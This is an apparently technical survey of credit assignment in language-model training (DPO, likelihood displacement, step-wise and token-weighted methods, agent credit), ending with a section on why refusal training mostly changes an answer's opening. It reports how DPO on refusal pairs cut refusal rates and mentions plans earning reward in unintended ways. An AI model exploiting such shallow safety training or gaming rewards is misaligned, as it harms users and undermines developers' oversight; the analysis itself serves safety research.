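The first pair trains only the last step. The second pair pushes the irrelevant opener exactly as hard as the method, and pushes the last steps less because they were already likely.

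DPO's updates to the opener can cancel out over many pairs. Suppose the current policy generates both answers in each pair, and a correct answer is always preferred to a wrong one. DPO's first update is then β times the RLOO update for a group of two, so its average is β times the true policy gradient, which is zero for the opener.

But developers often train on a fixed set of pairs, where chance imbalances don't go away. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in the opener, and annotators with no real preference happen to pick "Sure" in 55 of them. The loss is lowest when β times the log-odds of "Sure" equals log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the log-odds are 2, and the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

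### A value function inside the policy

The same loss also has a token-level interpretation. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and show that the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

V* is the soft value of a prefix, the highest expected score that any policy could reach from there after subtracting the KL penalty. With a terminal reward, it works out as

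$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

The reward r is zero until the last token, where the score takes the place of the next value. So at the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio is its change in soft value. For the example with β = 1:

| Token | Soft value before | Soft value after | Log-ratio at the optimum | One-step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
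| "Sure" or "Well" | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.620 | 0.865 | +0.245 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.620 | 0.295 | −0.325 | −0.3 |
| Correct last step after G | 0.865 | 1 | +0.135 | +0.2 |
| Wrong last step after G | 0.865 | 0 | −0.865 | −0.8 |

For "Sure", G and a correct step, the log-ratios add up to 0.380, which is the score, 1, minus the soft value at the start. The opener gets no credit, as it should. The other numbers differ from the one-step advantages because soft values are calculated as if the policy will improve at later tokens too. The difference grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, G's change in soft value is only 0.047, because the optimal policy would nearly always finish correctly after either method.

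Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the incorrect tokens. The researchers call this evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study, but it shows that a model trained on whole-answer comparisons can assign credit to the specific words that make a summary wrong. This is presumably because factual errors recur in many rejected summaries, while neutral words appear in both preferred and rejected ones.

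### Why preferences don't settle the credit of each token

The formula describes the exact optimum. If we knew the preferences between all possible answers to a prompt, they would determine the probability of every answer, and therefore of every token. A real dataset compares only a few answers, and each comparison constrains only the difference between the two answers' totals.

Suppose the data for our example consist of one comparison, repeated many times, in which annotators prefer "Sure", G, correct to "Well", B, wrong 73% of the time. This is the rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for scores of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the loss is lowest for any policy whose two total log-ratios differ by 1. Many policies meet that condition:

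| Policy | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of G | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opener changes | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the method changes | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gradient descent from the starting model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Exact optimum | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

All four fit the data equally well, but the first has learned nothing useful. Gradient descent splits the change evenly between the opener and the method because their gradients are equally large. Other comparisons could separate them, such as one where only the openers differ, or one between an answer with "Sure" and B and an answer with "Well" and G.

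Preferences over whole answers can't show when a reward arrived, no matter how many are collected. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, because both produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Preferences therefore can't distinguish a reward of 0.6 for G and 0.4 for the last step from a reward of 1 at the end. Zhang accordingly treats ratios between policies as proxies for credit unless someone has checked them against actual continuations or interventions.

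### Gradient entanglement

The tables above give each choice its own parameter. In a real network the tokens share parameters, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely also affects the preferred one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, one small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

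$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where C is a positive number and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two long gradients point in similar directions. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the preferred answer changes by −C and the rejected one by −4C. The gap widens, as the loss requires, but both answers become less likely.

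Text that both answers share after their first difference can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose both answers start with "Sure" and end with a correct last step, but annotators prefer the one that uses method G because it is clearer than method B. Suppose also that a single parameter shifts the odds of a correct last step after either method. The preferred answer pushes this parameter up by only 0.2, because the step was already likely after G. The rejected answer pushes it down by 0.8, because the step was unlikely after B. Training therefore makes a correct last step less likely, even though both answers are correct. If five such steps followed the method, each with its own parameter, their combined drop in log-probability would outweigh the gain on G, and the whole preferred answer would become less likely.

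Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove a general version for answers that differ in one token, assuming the text after that token is at least as predictable in the preferred answer. In a simplified model, the probability of the preferred answer's shared opening stays the same, the differing token becomes more likely, and the shared ending becomes less likely. In a model whose tokens share a last layer, the opening's probability can also change, although the opening contributes nothing to the gradient.

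They tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the log-probability of the right answer rose. When both continued with "sentiment", it fell, and it fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were often closely aligned. The measured inner products were too small for the formula to predict the fall. The researchers suspect that the approximation, which holds for very small steps, was too loose. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the role of shared endings than for the exact threshold.

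The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers also rose or fell together in larger models. On summaries of Reddit posts, both ended up higher for Mistral 7B and lower for Llama-3 8B, while the gap between them grew in both models. Adding a loss term that rewards the preferred answer's likelihood consistently raised that likelihood.

### Where the lost probability goes

When the preferred answer becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall likelihood displacement, and consider it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers. In their simplest test, a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They trained it with DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs:

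| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

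A model scores each possible token by taking the inner product of its internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a toy example where "No" is preferred to "Never", each vector has two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which is the direction of less negative, plainer words. Adding this difference to the state raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. The probability of "No" therefore falls if "Yes" was initially more likely than "Never".

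This seems to contradict Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, who prove that training on a pair of single-token responses raises the probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the rejected one. Their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer, and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over a limited set of tokens. Razin and colleagues let the internal states change too, which is closer to real training.

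For longer answers, they add up the internal states at every position, which gives a vector H_w for the preferred answer and H_l for the rejected one. Their CHES score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition under which entanglement makes the preferred answer less likely, but with internal states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of the score. Sets with higher scores led to larger falls in the preferred answer's probability, and on the UltraFeedback dataset the order by score matched the order by size of fall exactly for every model. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict the falls, so the falls depend on how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers, which can't be determined from their wording alone.

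The most serious result came from training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each pair consisted of two sampled answers to the same prompt, with refusals preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pair contained no information about whether to refuse. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new prompts. Adding a term that imitates the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more than adding this term did.

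The preferred answer's probability can fall even when training is working properly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio over the starting model's own answers is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is below zero whenever training changes the model. In our example at β = 1, it is 0.5 × 0.245 − 0.5 × 0.325 = −0.04 for the method token. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers first. Those answers are then typical of the starting model, so they should become less likely on average. This explains some of the decline in ordinary training, but it doesn't justify a shift from refusals to harmful answers.

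### Pairs that share a correct beginning

Since a shared prefix cancels, a developer can direct the credit by choosing where the answers diverge. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, Step-DPO does this for mathematics by keeping a solution's correct steps up to the first mistake, then comparing a correct next step with the wrong one. In our example, preferring "Sure", G to "Sure", B would train only the method.

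But the pair needs a label, which a whole-answer preference can't provide. According to *GAW-PO* (2026), Step-DPO needs people or a strong language model to locate the error, and it also needs new continuations from that point. A judge that looks for mistakes could also miss a choice like B, which isn't wrong in itself but leads to success less often.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, which finds such choices by resampling to estimate the chance of success after each token. It then builds DPO pairs around the tokens that change this chance sharply. In one illustration, the chance of success started at 0.31 and was estimated at each point from 529 continuations, enough for a standard error of about 0.02. Pivotal tokens weren't necessarily rare, and one had a 0.31 probability of being sampled.

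*GPO* (2025) connects such pairs to the advantage. It assumes that the starting model writes both the shared prefix and the two alternative steps, and that the advantage determines which one wins. Under these assumptions, the best policy from step-wise DPO also maximizes the log-probability of each step, weighted by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, a)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 1, the step-wise version would raise the probability of G to 0.646, close to the 0.639 at the optimum for whole answers. With β = 0.1, the probability would be 0.998, compared with 0.80 at the whole-answer optimum. The step-wise version credits G according to how the starting model finishes each method, whereas the whole-answer optimum accounts for the last step improving too.

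GPO's method, which concentrates on critical steps, beat plain DPO on all seven reported measures, by 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains, both from 20.00 to 26.67, would each amount to two extra problems on a test of 30.

Other variants use more of the step information. *Full-Step-DPO* trains on all steps, using rewards from a process reward model, instead of only the first wrong one. *CPL* (2024) argues that stopping at the first error explores too few alternatives, and uses estimated advantages to give more weight to pairs with a large difference. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of an agent's failed attempt to find which one caused the failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

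Precise pairs can still suffer from displacement. Two alternatives after the same prefix start from the same internal state, and they may be as close in meaning as "No" and "Never". A shared prefix ensures that the update targets the right choice, but the probability that the rejected option loses may not go to the preferred one.

### Weights for individual tokens

The alternative is to keep complete answers and give their tokens different weights. *MuSC* (2025) writes the general form as

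$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_t w_t^{w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_t w_t^{l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})}\right)$$

Ordinary DPO sets every w to 1. The weights have to come from somewhere, and the methods differ mainly in their source.

Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) adds a KL constraint at each token to control how far the policy drifts, but it adds no information about which tokens mattered. *TGDPO* (2025) found that TDPO's results were very close to plain DPO's. The TGDPO method takes token weights from a model that has already learned token-level rewards. In one comparison on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, TDPO scored 11.0, TGDPO with rewards from a DPO model scored 12.8, and TGDPO with rewards from SimPO, a related preference method,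 scored 26.9. The source of the rewards therefore mattered far more than token weighting itself.

cDPO, from *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024), looks for the tokens that lead wrong solutions astray. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), which reproduces the method, describes how it trains one auxiliary model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. Contrasting their predictions gives each token in a wrong solution a score s_t, which is low for critical tokens, and the token's weight is 1 − s_t. As with the similar ratio in OPPO, B would stand out in our example and the opener would not.

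If we weight only the rejected answer and leave the preferred answer's weight at 1, a token in the shared prefix gets a net weight of 1 − (1 − s_t) = s_t instead of 0. As a side effect, training raises the probability of harmless shared tokens, much as imitating the preferred answer would.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) derives the weights from the model being trained. It makes a token's credit proportional to the size of its current log-ratio, adjusted for confidence, and updates it throughout training. The reported gains over DPO are up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. The method needs no outside model, but it can reinforce early mistakes. After training on "Sure", G, correct over "Well", B, wrong, the log-ratios of "Sure" and G are equal in size, so only other pairs can show which one deserves the credit.

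*GAW-PO* addresses entanglement by measuring how the update from each rejected token interacts with the update from the preferred answer, then adjusting that token's penalty accordingly. An earlier approach compared tokens without their context, so a wrong "2" in a calculation counted as shared if the correct solution contained a "2" anywhere. Measuring the updates avoids that error. The method aims to keep the penalties from harming the preferred answer, not to find the token that caused the failure.

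*TokenRatio* (2026) instead changes the preference model by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to individual tokens, but it still trains only on comparisons between whole answers. The paper proves that its loss leads to the best token-level policy if that preference model is correct, so the token-level detail comes from the assumption rather than from the annotators.

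## Is one score for every token good enough?

One score per answer is enough to improve a model that already gets some answers right, though training may require many answers. If the model almost never succeeds, it learns almost nothing from the final score, however the trainer divides that score among the tokens. For agents that act over many turns, assigning credit more finely has brought modest gains, though part of those gains may have other causes.

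Broadcast credit works in practice. *Back to Basics* argued in 2024 that preference training can treat a whole answer as one choice, and DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model R1 with the same weight on every token of an answer. But the popularity of broadcast credit is weak evidence that it is the best option, because several alternatives Yang and colleagues survey have had little testing.

### Can final scores replace step-by-step rewards?

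Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt. They assume a fixed dataset of n attempts with H steps each. Every step has a true but hidden reward, and the total lies between 0 and 1. From a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the learner picks the function whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It can then pass these estimated rewards to any algorithm that needs one per step. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

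$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le c\, H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here J is the policy's expected total reward under the true rewards, Ĵ is its expected total under the estimated rewards, and c is a constant. C(π) measures coverage as the largest factor, over all states and actions, by which π takes an action in a state more often than the policy that produced the data.

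Suppose a lock has ten switches, each attempt is scored by the share of switches in the right position, and the dataset consists of random settings. Any given switch is in the right position in half of the data, so C is 2 for a policy that always sets every switch correctly. The complete correct setting appears only once in 1,024 attempts, but it can still be worked out from the total scores. For example, attempts with the first switch right average 0.55, and attempts with it wrong average 0.45. A cruder analysis, based on how often whole attempts appear in the data, would put 1,024 in the formula instead of 2.

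Jia and colleagues conclude that final scores are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can be enormous:

| Number of steps, H | Factor in the error, H^1.5 | Extra data needed to offset it, H³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 switches | 32 | 1,000 |
| 20 reasoning steps | 89 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

These are upper bounds, and real learners may do far better. But Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that some penalty is unavoidable in the worst case. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the best possible method needs a number of attempts proportional to H⁴, which they put at one factor of H more than step rewards require. At 10,000 steps, that factor alone means at least 10,000 times as much data. Learning from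 preference pairs has the same dependence on H.

For language models, coverage is a bigger problem than the polynomial factor. The proof by Jia and colleagues relies on different attempts passing through the same state. If two openings lead to one state and the estimated rewards are off by different amounts on each, the same continuations can't cancel both errors, so the mistake shows up in the totals. In text, the state is the prefix, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The last prefix contains nearly the whole answer, so C becomes the coverage of whole answers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they apply their result to DPO. If a policy always writes the 200-token text from the earlier example, where each token has a probability of 0.9, C exceeds a billion. The guarantee is then useless, but so is the corresponding guarantee for step rewards.

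The theorem also doesn't address the question most developers face. When a verifier scores only the finished answer, the true reward of every earlier step is zero, so a dataset of step rewards would contain exactly the same information as a dataset of final scores. In practice, process supervision adds a judgment about each step, such as whether it is sound or how much it changes the chance of success. For this case, Jia and colleagues show separately that the one-step advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, because the advantages add up to the final score minus a constant. Rewarding each step with the expected score after it, instead of the change in expected score, can favor the wrong policy.

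### When correct answers are rare

Suppose the score is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise, and the lock opens only if every switch is right. Ren and Xie prove that with this kind of score, a learner with a fixed dataset may need a number of attempts proportional to 2^H, even if C stays small. With 30 switches, a random setting opens the lock about once in a billion attempts, while a learner that got feedback on each switch would need only a few.

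Such gaps can arise even in short problems. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features. With only a final score, the number of attempts the learner needs grows exponentially with d, even though it can choose what to try next. With a reward at each step, the number grows with d².

A mathematical proof resembles the lock, since one false step can spoil it, but a language model doesn't guess at random. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study how much this helps. In their simplified model, training changes only the last layer, and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If the starting model writes that answer with probability α, reducing the error to ε takes roughly

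$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

scored answers, where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. This is affordable if α is 0.1. If the model does no better than guessing among k options at each of N positions, α is k^(−N), and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer. In the worst case, no method that relies on final scores can avoid this barrier.

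The barrier disappears if a checker reports after every token whether the answer is still correct. The number of checks then grows only linearly with length. In the paper's simulations, the starting model practically never solved some prompts. These stayed unsolved when it trained on final scores, but its results on them improved when it trained with the checker. Such a perfect checker rarely exists, and methods that only predict or divide the final score can't replace it because it provides information that the final score lacks. If every rollout scores 0, a critic learns to predict 0, fresh continuations average 0, and there is no reward to divide among the tokens.

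Developers can also start with easier problems. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified task in which the model has to carry out several steps in a row. Training directly on long tasks with only a final reward requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps, because long attempts rarely succeed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a 10-step attempt succeeds 11% of the time, but a 50-step attempt succeeds only 0.0014% of the time. Increasing the length gradually keeps the model at lengths where it sometimes succeeds, so it can learn even when every token gets the same score. The total data required then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, much as it would with step rewards.

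Older evidence suggests that step labels help when someone can provide them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained some reward models on step labels and others on final outcomes, then had each pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels did significantly better at every dataset size. One weakness of final-answer labels is that they count a solution as good even if faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer. But choosing among finished solutions is a different task from training a policy, where such lucky successes can average out over many rollouts.

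### Is broadcast credit just supervised training?

Another objection to broadcast credit is that it amounts to supervised training on filtered answers. With a pass-or-fail score and no baseline, it does. Wrong answers get a weight of 0 and correct ones a weight of 1, so the update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, just as fine-tuning on them would. Adding a baseline also pushes the model away from wrong answers, but it does not change the average direction of the update.

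That average direction is the gradient of the expected score, so the resemblance isn't a flaw in itself. The important difference from ordinary fine-tuning is that the model keeps writing new answers. In the three-token example, suppose training changes only the choice between the good method, G, and the bad one. G occurs in 80% of correct answers, so a model that imitated one fixed batch of them would pick G 80% of the time and improve no further. If it then wrote new answers and imitated the correct ones again, it would pick G 94% of the time, and 98% after another round.

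Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use this rule without a baseline and prove that it needs nearly the smallest possible number of scored answers in their setting, so a better estimate of the advantage would not improve the worst-case rate. This is a strong reply to the objection, but it assumes that each prompt has only one correct answer, in which case every token in a successful answer should be rewarded. The proof doesn't cover answers that succeed despite a bad choice, which are the reason to want finer credit.

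### Updating only the uncertain tokens

Some methods keep the shared score but apply it to only part of the text. CARL, an agent method that Zhang describes, trains only on the actions the policy was most uncertain about. It matched the version that trains on every action while using 72% fewer gradient updates. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, masking near-certain tokens accounted for most of the improvement over GRPO.

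Near-certain tokens have small gradients, which can explain much of this. If 200 of an answer's 1,000 token choices are 50-50 and the rest are 99 to 1, the 50-50 choices contribute 86% of the expected squared gradient. A method can therefore ignore most tokens and perform as well as one that trains on all of them, even though the tokens it keeps all share one score.

Successful training on a minority of tokens therefore doesn't show that broadcast credit fails. Uncertainty also doesn't identify the tokens that matter, because the irrelevant opener in the three-token example is also a choice between equally likely options.

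### Credit in multi-turn agents

The case for finer credit is stronger for agents, because one run can contain dozens of actions. ArCHer, which Zhang describes as the pioneering method of this kind, divides the problem into two levels. A critic learns the value of each complete turn from stored runs, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the tokens within that turn.

Zhang also describes the "echo trap", a failure that the RAGEN project found in agents trained with GRPO. The agent keeps repeating the same action, such as calling one tool with the same inputs. RAGEN attributes this to noise in the score for the whole episode, which fails to separate useful exploration from repetition. RAGEN gives less weight to actions whose credit is uncertain. Noise can make a useless habit stick, as the random drift in the opening illustrates, but it doesn't explain why the habit should be repetition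 in particular.

Agents have an advantage over models that write text in one go, because different runs can reach the same state of the environment, such as the same web page. A method called GiGPO groups actions that start from the same state and compares them with each other, without a critic. According to Zhang, it beat GRPO on two agent benchmarks.

*TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a task in which the model reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short memory after each one. To tell good updates from bad ones, TAMTRL shows a copy of the model only the relevant passages and measures the probability that the copy assigns to each memory update. It rescales this probability to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the final score to get the reward for that turn.

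If a correct run's two updates get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and a wrong run also has two updates, the four rewards are 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, which average 0.3. Before scaling, the weights are +0.6 and 0 for the correct run, and −0.3 for both updates in the wrong one. The method distinguishes updates in successful runs, but it still penalizes good and bad updates equally in failed runs. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements on seven benchmarks with two small models. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information the method needs, which is annotations of which passages are relevant.

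### FACTOR

A more carefully controlled experiment comes from Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*. Their method, FACTOR, sets each action's credit A_t to the change in a critic's prediction, plus any reward, and then divides it among the action's tokens:

$$w_{t,j} = L_t\, \rho_{t,j}\, A_t, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{L_t} \rho_{t,j} = 1$$

Here t counts actions instead of tokens, L_t is the number of tokens in action t, and w_{t,j} is the weight on its token j. To train the critic, FACTOR returns to two earlier states and samples four short continuations from each. It computes the shares ρ by giving a copy of the model the environment's response to the action. If the action has positive credit, tokens that the response makes more probable get a larger share. The token weights in an action always average to A_t, so the copy can move credit between tokens but can't change the action's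 total.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with each method. They tested it on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), all in text form. SERL, the main comparison, broadcasts the episode's score but adjusts token weights with similar hints. It also trains the model to match the predictions it makes with the hint, and FACTOR keeps this component. The success rates, in percent, were:

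| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| SERL, trained for longer | 90.4 | 80.6 | 45.3 |
| FACTOR, same credit for every action | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| FACTOR, credit shuffled among actions | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

FACTOR beat GRPO by 13 to 18 points, but credit for individual actions accounts for only a small part of that lead. When every action got the same credit, success fell by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points. Most of the rest presumably comes from the imitation component that FACTOR shares with SERL.

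On WebShop, shuffling the credit among actions did not lower performance, so the improvement there can't depend on FACTOR finding the right action. On ScienceWorld, shuffling lowered performance by 4 points, which is better evidence that the placement of credit matters.

Ma and colleagues link the larger gain on ScienceWorld to its longer tasks, but the setup described in their appendix may also explain it. On this benchmark, they used the raw score of 1 or 0 without subtracting a group average, even for GRPO. With broadcast credit, a failed episode's score of 0 therefore contributes nothing to the update. FACTOR can still learn from failures because it gives an action negative credit when the predicted value falls. Its value differences also remove much of the noise that a baseline would have removed. Some of the 3.5-point gain might disappear if broadcast credit had a proper baseline.

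FACTOR also needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much wall-clock time. The longer SERL run matched FACTOR's GPU use but not its number of interactions, which may matter more when an agent's tools are slow or expensive. FACTOR's estimated credit had the same sign as a more thorough resampling estimate for 84% of actions. With other models, FACTOR's lead over SERL ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 points.

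### How much of the reported gain comes from better credit?

Zhang also recorded what evidence each of the 42 fully checked papers reports:

| Evidence in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that uses one score per episode | 40 |
| Test of the credit mechanism on its own | 39 |
| Same model, data and compute budget for both methods | 19 |
| Figure for the extra cost of assigning credit | 21 |
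| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers compare their method with whole-episode credit, but fewer than half fully match the model, data and budget in that comparison. In the others, extra computation or different training data could explain part of the gain. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. The papers aren't a random sample, and a missing figure doesn't mean that a method fails.

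In FACTOR, the scores of GRPO runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. If two methods were equally good, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of almost 2 points, so a gain of that size is weak evidence of improvement unless the runs are repeated. On AIME, the small number of problems by itself gives a score of 50% a standard error of about 9 points.

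Ordinary training settings can matter nearly as much as the credit rule. Ma and colleagues reran SERL from its public code and found that averaging the loss over actions instead of tokens raised its scores by 1.3, 1.4 and 2.4 points, more than half of what action credit added to FACTOR on each benchmark. This rerun is useful, but it came from a rival group, so independent replication is still needed. Outsiders could also resolve a small discrepancy in the FACTOR paper. Its appendix lists 13 ALFWorld test games in which the agent must place two objects, but a success rate of 88.2% over three runs is impossible with 13 games and fits 17.

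Few agent papers use the same benchmark, so results are hard to compare across groups. Zhang also found no systematic study of whether a fixed compute budget is better used for many rollouts with broadcast credit or fewer rollouts with finer credit. He conjectures that more rollouts may be better for short reasoning tasks, and that finer credit is likely to be worth the extra compute for long agent tasks.

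## What does this mean for training models to be safe?

When a model learns from a final score, every token receives credit for what follows it. If the opening of an answer settles whether the answer is harmful, the model learns nothing from the score about the tokens after the opening. And when a plan earns reward in a way the model's developers didn't intend, training also reinforces the early steps that made the plan possible.

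### Why safety training mostly changes the opening

Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how its answers begin. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its trained chat version on harmful requests. The KL divergence between their next-token probabilities fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. A model trained this way may reliably refuse at the first word but be unlikely to switch to a refusal once it has begun a harmful answer.

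Young explains this pattern with the martingale decomposition, which shows that the average push on each token is weighted only by that token's own one-step advantage. Here the score measures the harm in a finished answer, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first k tokens determine that score. The expected harm is then the same whichever later tokens the model picks, so those tokens have an advantage of zero and get no push on average. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon, and concludes that standard training objectives can't produce safe behavior beyond it, however well developers optimize them.

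The zero-gradient result is correct under its assumptions, but the conclusion depends on how the scorer treats an answer that begins badly and then turns back. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request half the time, and turns back after such an opening with probability 0.01. One scorer judges only the opening. The other reads the whole answer and gives a harm score of 0 if the model turned back. Young's standard objective adds a KL penalty to w times the expected harm, where w sets how strongly training penalizes harm. For w = 5, we can work out the exact optimum from the closed form that DPO also uses:

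| Choice | Starting probability | Initial push, whole-answer scorer | Optimum, whole-answer scorer | Optimum, opening-only scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the start | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Turn back after a bad opening | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The pushes are measured per unit of w, and each choice has its own parameter. With the opening-only scorer, Young is right, and the model never learns to turn back. With the whole-answer scorer, the same standard objective has an optimum where the model turns back 60% of the time.

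That optimum is hard to reach through training, because the push towards turning back starts out 50 times weaker than the push towards refusing. The model rarely turns back, so its samples contain few examples in which turning back reduces harm. The push becomes another 30 times weaker once only 1.6% of the model's answers begin by complying, as at the optimum. As training on its own samples teaches the model to refuse, it leaves fewer samples from which the model could learn to recover. Young's bound covers this case too, since it limits the gradient at each position according to how much that position affects harm. But a weak gradient only slows learning, and doesn't make safe behavior at later positions impossible.

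The example also shows that a KL profile can be misleading. At the optimum with the whole-answer scorer, the KL divergence averaged over the model's own answers is 0.61 for the opening and only 0.03 for the choice to turn back. The second value is small because bad openings are now rare, even though the model's behavior after them has changed completely.

### What happens when positions share parameters

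Young's main result about where training ends up is that the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to that position's influence on harm. This holds when w is small and each position has its own parameters. In a real model, all positions share parameters, so learning to refuse at the first token can also change what the model does at the hundredth.

In an appendix on shared parameters, Young accepts that the model's behavior at later positions can change, but argues that these changes are irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with expected harm. That lack of correlation follows directly from the assumption that harm is already settled. If nothing the model writes after token k can affect the score, no change in its behavior there can be correlated with the score. The argument leaves open whether a model that has learned to refuse at the start also becomes more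 likely to turn back later, when turning back would help.

Young predicts that beyond the horizon, a trained model's probabilities should differ from the base model's, but the trained model should be about as likely as the base model to turn back from a harmful beginning. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this, but researchers could do so by measuring both quantities at several positions.

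### Rewarding recovery

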